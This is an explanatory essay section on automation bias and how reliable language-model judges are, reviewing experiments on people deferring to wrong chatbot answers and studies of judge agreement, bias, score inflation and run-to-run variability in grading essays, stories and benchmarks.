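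An experienced editor using a chatbot could make the same mistake, but the editor has their own judgement of the story to fall back on, and a first-time writer may not. The review's explanation of complacency in terms of competing tasks also fits the writer poorly. A pilot has to watch several instruments while flying, but someone alone with a story and a chatbot can usually take as long as they like. If competing tasks were the whole explanation, we would expect people using chatbots to check much more carefully than pilots.

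### Experiments with chatbots

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven reasoning problems, each with an intuitive answer that is wrong. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

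In the first experiment, 238 of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot on any problem, and the other 121 worked alone. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to about half of the problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation either way. Participants who had the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

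The 79.8% figure overstates the harm the chatbot did. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, so many of those who "followed" a wrong answer would probably have given it without help. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People working alone were right 45.8% of the time, while those with access to the chatbot were right 31.5% of the time on problems where it was wrong and 71.0% of the time on problems where it was accurate.

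These figures include people who never opened the chat. If the chatbot affected only those who did, its wrong answers reduced their accuracy by about 27 percentage points (14.3 ÷ 0.528), and its correct answers raised it by about 46 points (25.2 ÷ 0.544). With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, people with access to the chatbot would have been right about 51% of the time, slightly more often than people working alone. As in the flight task, the help outweighed the harm, even though the chatbot was wrong far more often than the flight aid.

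People with access to the chatbot were also more confident (77.0% against 65.3%), and their confidence did not fall significantly when they received more wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They consider it broader than automation bias because a person stops reasoning altogether. But they recorded which answers people gave and, unlike Manzey, did not log what people examined. Someone who tried to check the chatbot's sum and made a mistake would look the same in their data as someone who never tried.

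Limited time and attention don't explain these results very well. In the second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds for each problem and others had no limit. Those with the time limit followed 72.3% of the wrong answers, and those without it followed 74.6%.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after every problem whether they had been right. Among those who consulted the chatbot, this raised the rejection rate for wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, despite repeated evidence that the chatbot made mistakes.

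This experiment combined money and feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied feedback separately, in conversations about science, logic and probability questions. With feedback, a consistently correct assistant persuaded people 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the correct assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, so people had not learned which assistant to believe. The short-story writer has a reason to be careful, because they could lose the fee, but gets no feedback on the verdict before paying.

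### Losing the option of "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions because the language model they used almost always got them wrong.

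In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the later experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with it answered 9.2% correctly. Some people with AI must therefore have given up answers they would have got right on their own. One of these experiments measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

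Marcoccia and colleagues then paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one and left their pay unchanged if they declined to answer. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI and money at stake were right 17% of the time, declined 2% of the time and were wrong about 81% of the time. They lost about 6.4 cents per question on average, when declining every question would have cost them nothing. Those without AI were right 33% of the time and declined 21% of the time, so they lost about 1.3 cents per question.

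In the next experiment, every question came with a reminder of the payments. People with AI declined 8% of the time, compared with 2% when no money was at stake, but people without AI declined 41% of the time. When people had access to the AI, payment also made them consult it less often and answer more accurately. They could evidently resist its advice to some extent when they had a reason to.

In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw argues that showing people an AI answer is different from letting them decide whether to consult a live assistant. That choice may matter, but it seems to make little difference to how often people decline to answer. When Marcoccia and colleagues displayed the advice automatically and paid nothing for accuracy, people declined 1% of questions, against 35% without AI. When people could choose whether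 to see the advice, they declined 2%, against 32% without AI.

The writer of the story can likewise decline to judge it by saying "I can't tell whether this is good enough", which may well be the writer's most accurate answer. The chatbot's score of 8.5 makes it easy to stop saying so.

### How far the results carry over to quality

The 80% from the reasoning problems is how often people followed the chatbot when it was wrong, not the chance that a chatbot will mislead its user. Shaw and Nave chose how often it gave wrong answers. If a chatbot were wrong on about 5% of similar problems and people followed 80% of its wrong answers, they would accept a wrong answer in 4% of consultations, compared with about 40% in the experiment. But people who rarely see errors may check less. In Manzey's second experiment, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted the wrong diagnosis,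 compared with 2 of the 44 who had.

Some claims in a verdict on quality are as easy to check as a gauge. If a contest accepts stories of up to 3,000 words and the chatbot calls a 3,400-word story ready to submit, a writer who pays the fee without reading the rules has made a clear commission error. The misplaced letter is also easy to check, because anyone who reads the scenes in order can find it.

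The writer has no gauge to check the chatbot's 8.5 against. They could look for other evidence, by reading last year's winning stories or asking two friends who read a lot of fiction, and failing to do so would fit the definition of automation bias. But an experimenter couldn't say afterwards that the writer should have believed the friends over the chatbot. Researchers can still measure whether people look for other evidence, and whether the chatbot's verdict changes an opinion they had written down beforehand.

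It isn't clear whether people would defer to a chatbot more or less on quality than on arithmetic. They might defer less, because someone who readily accepts that a computer can do a sum they can't may still feel entitled to their own taste in stories. But they might defer more, because a first-time writer can't check a chatbot's score of 8.5 the way someone working on the bat-and-ball problem can check an answer by adding up the prices.

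### When following the machine is reasonable

Accepting advice without checking it is often sensible. Marcoccia and colleagues say that following AI advice is usually rational, and Shaw and Nave describe cognitive surrender as "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. Even in the flight task, obeying the aid blindly would have scored higher than the unaided students did. The aided students' behaviour still counts as a bias because they had better information on the same screen, which they knew was always accurate.

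Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions the AI would get wrong so that nobody could explain the results as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know the advice was wrong, and whether delegating is sensible depends on what a person has reason to expect beforehand. When the researchers tried several leading models, these often answered most of the film questions correctly, so someone used to such models had some grounds for expecting a right answer. People working alone were also not very confident, so those who gave up a correct answer may have remembered it only faintly and reasonably thought the AI was a better source.

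A fairer test is whether checking would have been worth the effort. Suppose the advice is wrong with probability p, a check would catch the mistake with probability q, catching it would prevent a loss L, and checking takes effort c, measured in the same units as L. On average, checking is worthwhile if p × q × L is greater than c.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot's verdict of "ready to submit" is wrong 40% of the time and the entry fee is $25. If rereading the story gives the writer a 10% chance of noticing a wrong verdict, it saves $1 on average, which may not be worth an evening. If a professional reader would notice half the time, hiring one saves $5 on average, which doesn't justify a bill of $60. It is therefore reasonable for the writer to pay the fee without checking. But for a novelist who stands to lose $40,000 by giving up a salary because of a similar verdict, the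 same professional reader would save $8,000 on average.

Non-experts' own checks have a low q. The less someone knows about fiction, the less they gain from rereading, and the more reasonable it looks to accept the verdict and move on. Accepting it is reasonable only if the verdict is better than the writer's own guess, and a writer who has just received an 8.5 doesn't know p, so they can't tell whether it is.

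## How accurate raw verdicts are, and what processing adds

Researchers estimate how often a model's verdicts are wrong by comparing them with human judgements of the same work. Many of these comparisons are about quality, unlike most experiments on automation bias. In the largest ones, however, the model chooses between two chatbot answers, which is a different task from telling a writer whether a short story is ready to submit. Researchers also process the verdicts in many of these comparisons, so the results are only a rough guide to how accurate raw verdicts are.

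### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure is the share of items on which the model and a human give the same verdict. That share can be high even if the model can't tell good work from bad. If an editor calls 80% of stories good, a program that calls every story good will agree with the editor 80% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that two raters actually reach (p_o), subtracts the agreement they would reach by chance (p_e), and divides the result by the most they could have gained over chance:

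κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two raters each say "good" 80% of the time and agree on 80% of items. By chance, both would say "good" on 64% of items (0.8 × 0.8) and both would say "bad" on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so chance agreement (p_e) is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375, which means their agreement is just over a third of the way from chance to perfect. The program that calls everything good agrees with the editor on 80% of items, but chance agreement is also 80%, so its kappa is 0.

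### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language-model judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgements in March and April 2026. They used three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled test items. For each item, the judge had to pick the better of two answers to the same request.

| Benchmark | Basis of the labels | Pairs | Raw agreement | Kappa |
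|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Experts' preferences between open-ended answers | 2,391 | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 |
| JudgeBench | Objective correctness, in areas such as maths and coding | 350 | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 |
| RewardBench | One chosen and one rejected answer to an instruction | 2,981 | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 |

MT-Bench comes closest to a verdict on quality. The best judges agreed with the experts about 85% of the time in raw terms, but their kappa was only about 0.5. Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap, though Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance. The experts could prefer either answer or call a tie. If all three labels were equally common, two raters would agree a third of the time by chance, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78.

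Raw agreement leaves out every pair that the experts called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. If so, a kappa of 0.5 means that the judge and the experts gave the same label to about two-thirds of all pairs. The judges would then be doing well when the experts had a preference and much worse when the experts saw no difference.

Newer models have improved much more at judging correctness than at matching experts' preferences. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), GPT-4.1 (2025) and GPT-5.4 (2026) had kappas of 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench, which tests correctness, and 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench, which tests agreement with experts' preferences. One possible reason is that the experts' preferences vary too much for any judge to match them closely.

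Companies have released stronger models since the study. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers also had the models they tested reason little or not at all before answering. A current chatbot that reasons first is probably better at spotting a correct answer than these figures suggest, but there is less reason to expect a large improvement in matching people's preferences.

Rankings also shifted between benchmarks. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 came 17th on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. This was partly because the judges' MT-Bench scores were so close that tiny differences changed the order. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks. For most of the others, a good result on one kind of judgement did not reliably predict a good result on another, so users would need to decide how far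 to trust them separately for each kind.

### Order, length and repeatability

Some judges favour the answer in a particular position, either first or second. To measure this position bias, Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. A judge unaffected by order would pick the first answer half of the time, so they defined the bias as the distance of a judge's actual rate from one half. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small Alibaba model that picked one position about 69% of the time. Small and cheap models tended to have the most bias, though GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083.

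Earlier studies found that judges also preferred longer answers. In this test that bias was very small, with a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues used only one set of instructions and warn that the result may not hold for others.

A judge can be highly consistent and still biased. When asked the same question several times, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for consistency, where 1 is perfect. But reversing the order of the answers changed 18.9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 36.7% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also affected by the order, but less so. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent but useless, so getting the same verdict repeatedly from a chatbot doesn't mean it is right. Separately, many verdicts also vary between runs.

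### Essays

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, studied work closer to what people paste into a chatbot. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash re-mark 761 psychology assignments that three UK universities had already marked. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In automated scoring, people generally consider values above 0.70 acceptable and values above 0.80 strong, according to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026).

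Averaging the models' marks gave the best results, which were 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. Human markers also disagree with each other, and in earlier studies of psychology degrees, the correlation between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory courses. The strongest model's correlation with the human marks was within that range at Cambridge (0.67) and slightly below it at the other two universities.

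All three models bunched their marks around 61%. A 10-point difference between two essays' human marks corresponded to a difference of only 2.5 to 3 points in the models' marks. On average, the models gave essays that humans had marked below 50% 11.6 points more than the humans did, and gave first-class essays (70% and above) 11.9 points less. Any imperfect judge would show some of this pattern, because essays with extreme marks include some that the human marker rated too high or too low by chance. But the models' marks also varied less than the human marks at every university. So a student who receives a 62 from one of these models can't rule out that the essay is weak or excellent.

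As a baseline, giving every essay the average mark would have produced a typical error of 7.0 points at Nottingham (using root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight). Gemini's error there was 6.7, and the other two models' were 7.6. At Manchester Metropolitan, the error was 11.2 for this constant guess and 10.6 to 10.9 for the models. The models were clearly better only at Cambridge, with errors of 7.3 to 8.2 against 9.0. They did rank essays better than chance at every university, which a constant guess can't do.

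These weren't raw verdicts either, because the researchers had tried 27 sets of instructions and kept the most accurate one for each model. All the chosen instructions included the university's usual distribution of marks. A student who simply asks what mark an essay deserves gives the model neither tested instructions nor that distribution.

### Short stories and business ideas

A chatbot's scores for short stories can bunch at the top of the scale. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, asked Llama 3.3 70B to rate 100 stories by people and 100 by AI models from 1 to 5. For creativity, it gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5. Readers who didn't know which stories were which gave the human stories an average of 3.16 and the AI stories 3.27.

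For the human-written stories, Llama's creativity scores correlated only weakly with readers' scores (a rank correlation of 0.23, where 1 is perfect). For surprise, the correlation was 0.01. Each story had only about 2.2 readers, so the readers' averages were unreliable, which would lower the correlation for any judge. Llama, which came 20th on JudgeBench, is also an older model. Still, when a judge gives nearly every story close to full marks, a high score is almost no evidence that a story is unusually creative.

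Other studies of fiction are more encouraging. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a model agreed with human judgements 89.9% of the time on 100 samples, and humans agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. These percentages don't correct for chance, and the model was compared with the humans' combined judgement, which is easier to match than one person's. On the measures of quality, the model agreed with the humans slightly less than they agreed with each other.

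*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, a 2026 survey, describes a 2024 study in which three early models' scores had almost no correlation with experts' scores. The experts also had limited agreement with each other, with a kappa of only 0.41. A more recent study of 200 stories found fair to moderate agreement between three newer models and human readers. Models have probably become better judges of fiction, but disagreement among experts limits how accurate any judge can be.

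Experts disagree even more about business ideas. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, had experts score 307 AI-generated product ideas on six qualities. Their agreement, measured by a statistic related to kappa, was often close to zero. For ideas about language technology, it was 0.48 on market size but −0.23, worse than chance, on whether anyone needed the product. The experts agreed more on which ideas belonged in the better half.

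Models given only the scoring guide, most of them from the Qwen3 family, also had near-zero agreement with the experts on many of the qualities. Models that were also given examples of one expert's past scores usually matched that expert better than models given examples from other experts. This suggests that individual experts are fairly consistent but use different standards. A founder whose plan gets 7 out of 10 from a chatbot would therefore need to know whose standards the score reflects, and it may not reflect any particular expert's.

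### Fields that need expertise

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on advice that most people can't judge for themselves. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared pairs of chatbot answers to 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians' overall preferences 64% of the time and with the psychologists' 60% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 75% and 72% of the time. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by only four points in each field, equivalent to one question in 25.

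The experts' comments partly explain the disagreement. The experts objected to misleading or harmful advice, such as a diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms, but GPT-4 often overlooked such advice. It also tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the experts often preferred a short answer that a client could follow.

Newer models are far better than GPT-4 at some expert tasks. On JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 95.6% of the labels, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o. But those labels are based on objective correctness, and advice to a patient can be accurate and still be too long or unwise.

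AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a different weakness, found by a Singapore research group in 2025. The group had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The models typically accepted valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time. Because most of the feedback was valid, their overall accuracy looked high. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at catching invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but the worst at accepting valid feedback, at 83.8%. A student would have learned very little from a typical judge's approval of the feedback.

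### What the scale changes

The same model can give different verdicts on different scales. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They measured how closely the people's average scores matched the models' in absolute terms, with 1 as a perfect match. Across all items, agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

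The short-story writer's 8.5 is on a 0–10 scale, which did worst overall. But on open-ended answers from MT-Bench, 0–10 did best, with agreement of 0.570 compared with 0.517 for 0–5. That comparison used only 25 items, so it doesn't establish which scale suits quality verdicts. The task made much more difference than the scale. On 0–5, agreement was 0.905 when the question was how similar two sentences were, compared with 0.517 on MT-Bench.

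Changes to the scoring guide can also shift scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) listed the score descriptions in a different order or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.57 with the original guide and 0.56 to 0.60 with the altered ones. Some smaller models were less stable. Asking for a score out of 5 or a letter grade is therefore unlikely to turn a poor verdict into a good one.

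### Whether the verdict changes when the work does

A judge can agree with people for the wrong reasons, because length and formatting sometimes accompany quality. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simple programs that used only such surface features. These programs matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, so a judge could reach fairly high agreement there without responding to what the answers meant.

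The essay study shows signs of something similar. The models' combined mark correlated significantly with 20 of 33 measures of language and length, while the human mark did so with only five. This evidence is weaker because averaging several models' marks removes some noise, which makes correlations easier to detect, and because the difference did not appear at Nottingham.

Chen and colleagues tested how edits affected the verdicts of seven judges, who assessed whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed. Some edits changed only the style or layout, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others changed the claim itself. For example, a claim that a method "may improve performance" in one river basin might be edited to say that it improves performance in all basins, or does so "substantially and consistently". Human annotators decided which edits should change the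 verdict.

Each judge gave a graded score, and the researchers set the pass mark so that every judge kept its verdict after at least 90% of the irrelevant edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed them after only 31.9% of relevant ones. They were better at noticing when an edit made a claim cover more cases than when it made the claim sound more certain.

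A program that always gave the same verdict would score 100% on stability without judging anything, which is why the second figure matters. That figure covers only one narrow quality, overclaiming in science, and may not apply to fiction. If it did, a writer who fixed a weak ending would usually get the same verdict as before.

### What developers do before using verdicts

Developers who use models as judges can reduce errors from position bias by asking about each pair in both orders and accepting a winner only if it wins both times. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which correcting for order raised a judge's consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. Swapping the order removes verdicts that depend on it, but the remaining verdicts can still be wrong.

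Another common step is to add a rubric, a written description of what each score requires. A rubric makes the meaning of a score clearer, but it doesn't necessarily make the score more accurate. In the essay study, neither the universities' full marking criteria nor an instruction not to bunch marks made any of the three models more accurate, and the criteria increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 points. Telling the models how marks were usually distributed reduced Claude's and Gemini's errors by about half a point each but didn't help GPT-5.4. The best instructions differed by model, and a set that worked well at one university often didn't work well at another.

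Because developers can't predict which instructions will work, they need human labels for a sample of their own material. Norman and colleagues recommend that developers report kappa against human labels, test both orders, repeat every question at least three times and use at least two contrasting benchmarks. Corsi and colleagues set aside 153 of the 761 essays to choose instructions and measure errors. Claude marked too low, so they added 3.9 points to its marks on the remaining essays, which cut its average error from 7.39 points to 6.71. When they also stretched its marks to match the spread of the human ones, the average error rose to 7.58, because this magnified the mistakes too.

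Developers also combine several judges. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 10.4% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but still 20% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. The three essay-marking models all erred in the same direction on 63.4% of essays, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. Averaging their marks did not reliably beat the best single model at any university, though it doesn't require knowing which model is best.

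Accuracy also depends on how developers combine the verdicts. When the Singapore group used its 14 judges to estimate what share of a model's feedback was valid, a majority vote reduced the largest error only from 17.6% to 14.8%, because the judges were so lenient that a majority usually accepted bad feedback. The group then rejected any feedback that at least four of the 14 judges rejected, and the largest error fell to 2.8%. Using human labels to correct for each judge's leniency reduced it to 1.2%, but the labelling took about 200 hours.

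### Correcting the totals

The same kind of correction works with a single judge whose error rates the developer has measured. Suppose a judge passes 90% of ready manuscripts and 50% of unready ones, and 62 out of 100 manuscripts pass. If θ is the true share of ready manuscripts, then

0.62 = 0.9 × θ + 0.5 × (1 − θ)

and θ is 0.30. The 30 ready manuscripts produce 27 passes, and the 70 unready ones produce the other 35. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the general formula in this way, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it:

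θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of all work that the judge passes, q₁ is the share of ready work that it passes, and q₀ is the share of unready work that it fails. In the example, this gives (0.62 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.5 − 1), which is again 30%. The raw pass rate of 62% is more than double the true figure.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction works poorly when the judge barely separates good work from bad. In the example, one extra pass raises the estimate by 2.5 percentage points. If the judge passed 80% of unready work instead of 50%, it would raise the estimate by 10 points. Sometimes no correction is possible, as with a judge described in *Catching One in Five* (2026) that reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23.

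The correction also requires the error rates to be the same in the labelled sample and the rest of the material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether comments by different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The paper then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, assuming that the model's error rates were constant across all of them. This assumption can be risky. In the essay study, the same models with the same basic instructions were much less accurate at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge, even on essays with similar marks.

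### One verdict in a chat window

A corrected total doesn't show which manuscripts are good. In the invented example, 27 of the 62 manuscripts that passed were ready, so a writer whose manuscript passed would know only that it had a 44% chance of being ready. A writer whose manuscript failed would learn more, because only 3 of the 38 that failed were ready. These chances also depend on what people submit. If 70 of the 100 manuscripts had been ready, the same judge would have passed 63 of them and 15 of the others, and a pass would have been right 81% of the time.

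The short-story writer doesn't know how often the chatbot approves stories that aren't ready, or how many of the stories it's given are ready, and has no stories that have already been judged to test it on.

Most of the other steps don't help much with a single story. The writer could swap the order when comparing two openings, but not when asking for a score on one story. Pasting in the contest's judging criteria would tell the chatbot what the judges are looking for, but marking criteria didn't make the essay scores more accurate. The writer could also ask a second chatbot, but in the essay study the models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers. An 8.5 from a second chatbot would therefore probably be less reassuring than the same score from a second editor.

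## Different answers to the same question

If the short-story writer pasted the same story into a new chat and asked the same question, the chatbot might score it 7.5 instead of 8.5. The advice to match trust to capability depends on the machine having one capability at a time, so it isn't obvious what the writer's trust should match when the same story gets two different scores.

### Why the same story gets different scores

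One cause is random sampling, which means that the software picks each token by a random draw. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token. The table shows the earlier example of a score at different temperatures, with the original probabilities at temperature 1.

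| Temperature | Score starts with 7 | Score starts with 8 | Score starts with 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 26% | 69% | 5% |
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 10% |

Sampling also affects the words that come before the score. If a reply happens to start by discussing the rushed ending, the score may be lower than if it had started with the dialogue.

Even at temperature 0, the answer can change. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can affect the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding another 4 gives 1,000, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the calculations. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), says the main reason answers change is that batch size varies with server load.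 When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply builds on that choice.

The verdict also depends on the request. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning a judge unchanged altered 21.2% of its individual outcomes, and that asking it for only a label raised that share by 28.2 percentage points. In a chat window, the request includes the earlier conversation and any notes about the user that a memory feature adds. Separately, the verdict may change if the user objects to it.

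Finally, the company may change the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models on 977 Brazilian student essays marked out of 1,000. The average mark fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, equivalent to a drop from 8.5 to about 7.2 on a ten-point scale. It rose by 125 points between two versions of Amazon's Nova Lite. These were named versions, but Sunkavalli notes that some model names are aliases, so the model behind a name can change. A chat user who ignores release notes could miss either kind of change.

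### How much verdicts vary

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) provided early evidence from ratings of news summaries. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance. GPT-4's repeated ratings agreed with each other at 0.587, less than the 0.659 between different human raters. The paper doesn't give the temperature for this comparison, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

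In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each at a temperature of 0.6. On MT-Bench, the models' agreement with themselves ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. The most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. The study didn't measure how consistently people judge the same work twice, so these figures can't show that people are more consistent.

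Sunkavalli used newer judges to mark essays, a task closer to the short-story writer's request. At a temperature of 0.7, repeated marks for the same essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points out of 1,000, or 0.43 on a ten-point scale. Lowering the temperature to 0 removed 38% to 100% of this variation, depending on the model.

Some variation can therefore remain when sampling is off. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 60 sets of physics essays six times at temperature 0, and no set received the same total every time. The typical standard deviation was about 3 marks out of 100, but some totals varied by as much as 15. Two companies' servers each handled three of the runs, which may have added to the differences. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested fixed versions of Claude and Gemini at temperature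 0. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 0.13% for one judge to 5–10% for another, and was about 40% on close calls.

The task seems to matter at least as much as the temperature. On structured physics questions, 89–94% of DeepSeek's marks were the same every time. In *ListQA* (2026), a model scored lists of facts five times at a temperature of 0.7, and 86–90% of the items got the same score in all five runs. A user who has seen a chatbot answer factual questions consistently may therefore expect too much consistency from its verdicts on fiction.

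None of these experiments reproduced a consumer chat window, where users generally can't see or set the temperature. The closest may be *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), which graded 23 students' programming assignments five times each. The GPT-5 models it used don't allow a temperature below 1. GPT-5 gave only three students the same total every time, and one student's total varied by 5 points. GPT-4.1, at temperature 0, gave 15 students the same total every time, and no student's total varied by more than 1 point. The models differ in other ways, so temperature may not explain the whole gap. The test also used a detailed marking guide, which a chat user usually doesn't provide.

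Variation matters less to a developer who wants an average over many items, because many of the random changes cancel out. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, the rerun that changed 21.2% of individual outcomes moved the overall score by only about a point. The short-story writer has only one story, so this averaging doesn't help.

Small variations can matter when scores are close together. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that 12 judges' ratings of single answers changed between runs and bunched near the top of the scale. If a chatbot scores most stories between 8 and 9, a random change of half a point can move a story from the bottom of that range to the middle.

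### What averaging can fix

Suppose a panel of experts would give the story 7.0, and the chatbot's scores for it average 8.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Each score then has a constant error of 1.5 points and a random error of typically about 0.8 points.

If the writer asks nine times in separate chats and averages the scores, the random part of the error shrinks to 0.8/√9, or about 0.27. The constant part stays at 1.5, so the typical total error (root-mean-square) falls only from 1.70 to 1.52.

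Averaging can even make the decision worse. Suppose the writer will enter the contest if the score is at least 8, a standard that the panel's 7.0 doesn't meet. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a single score will wrongly lead the writer to enter 73% of the time. An average of nine will do so 97% of the time, because averaging makes it less likely that a low result will, by luck, stop the writer from entering.

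Averaging is more useful for comparing two drafts, provided the constant error is the same for both. If one draft is really half a point better, a single score for each will rank them correctly 67% of the time, and an average of nine scores for each will do so 91% of the time.

Real judges show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the Brazilian essays an average of 189 points below the human marks. Its typical error was 243 points after averaging three runs. If its random variation was typical of the 12 models, averaging any number of further runs would have reduced that error only to about 242. By contrast, using 100 human-marked essays to correct each model's average error reduced the typical error across the models from 191 points to 160. Some of the remaining error may be due to the human marks, which came from online practice platforms and were imperfect.

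Asking the same question repeatedly can still improve accuracy somewhat. When Haldar and Hockenmaier had models judge whether summaries were faithful to their articles, taking the majority of three verdicts raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Turning sampling off lowered it by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier interpret these drops as a trade-off between consistency and accuracy, but none was larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs.

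### Trusting a distribution

A chatbot can score the same work 8.5 and then 7.5 without any change in its capability. Each reply is one draw from the distribution of scores that the model could give to that request. Calibrated trust would have to reflect the whole distribution, including how far its centre is from an expert's judgement and how widely the scores spread. A user who sees only one reply cannot see that spread.

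This makes temporal specificity harder to achieve. The writer's trust should change when the distribution changes, for example after a model update, but not every time the score does. Suppose the writer revises the story, asks again a month later and gets a 7.5. The revision may have made the story worse, or the company may have switched to a model that gives lower scores. The drop may also be due to chance. With a standard deviation of 0.8, an unchanged story's score would drop by a point or more about 19% of the time.

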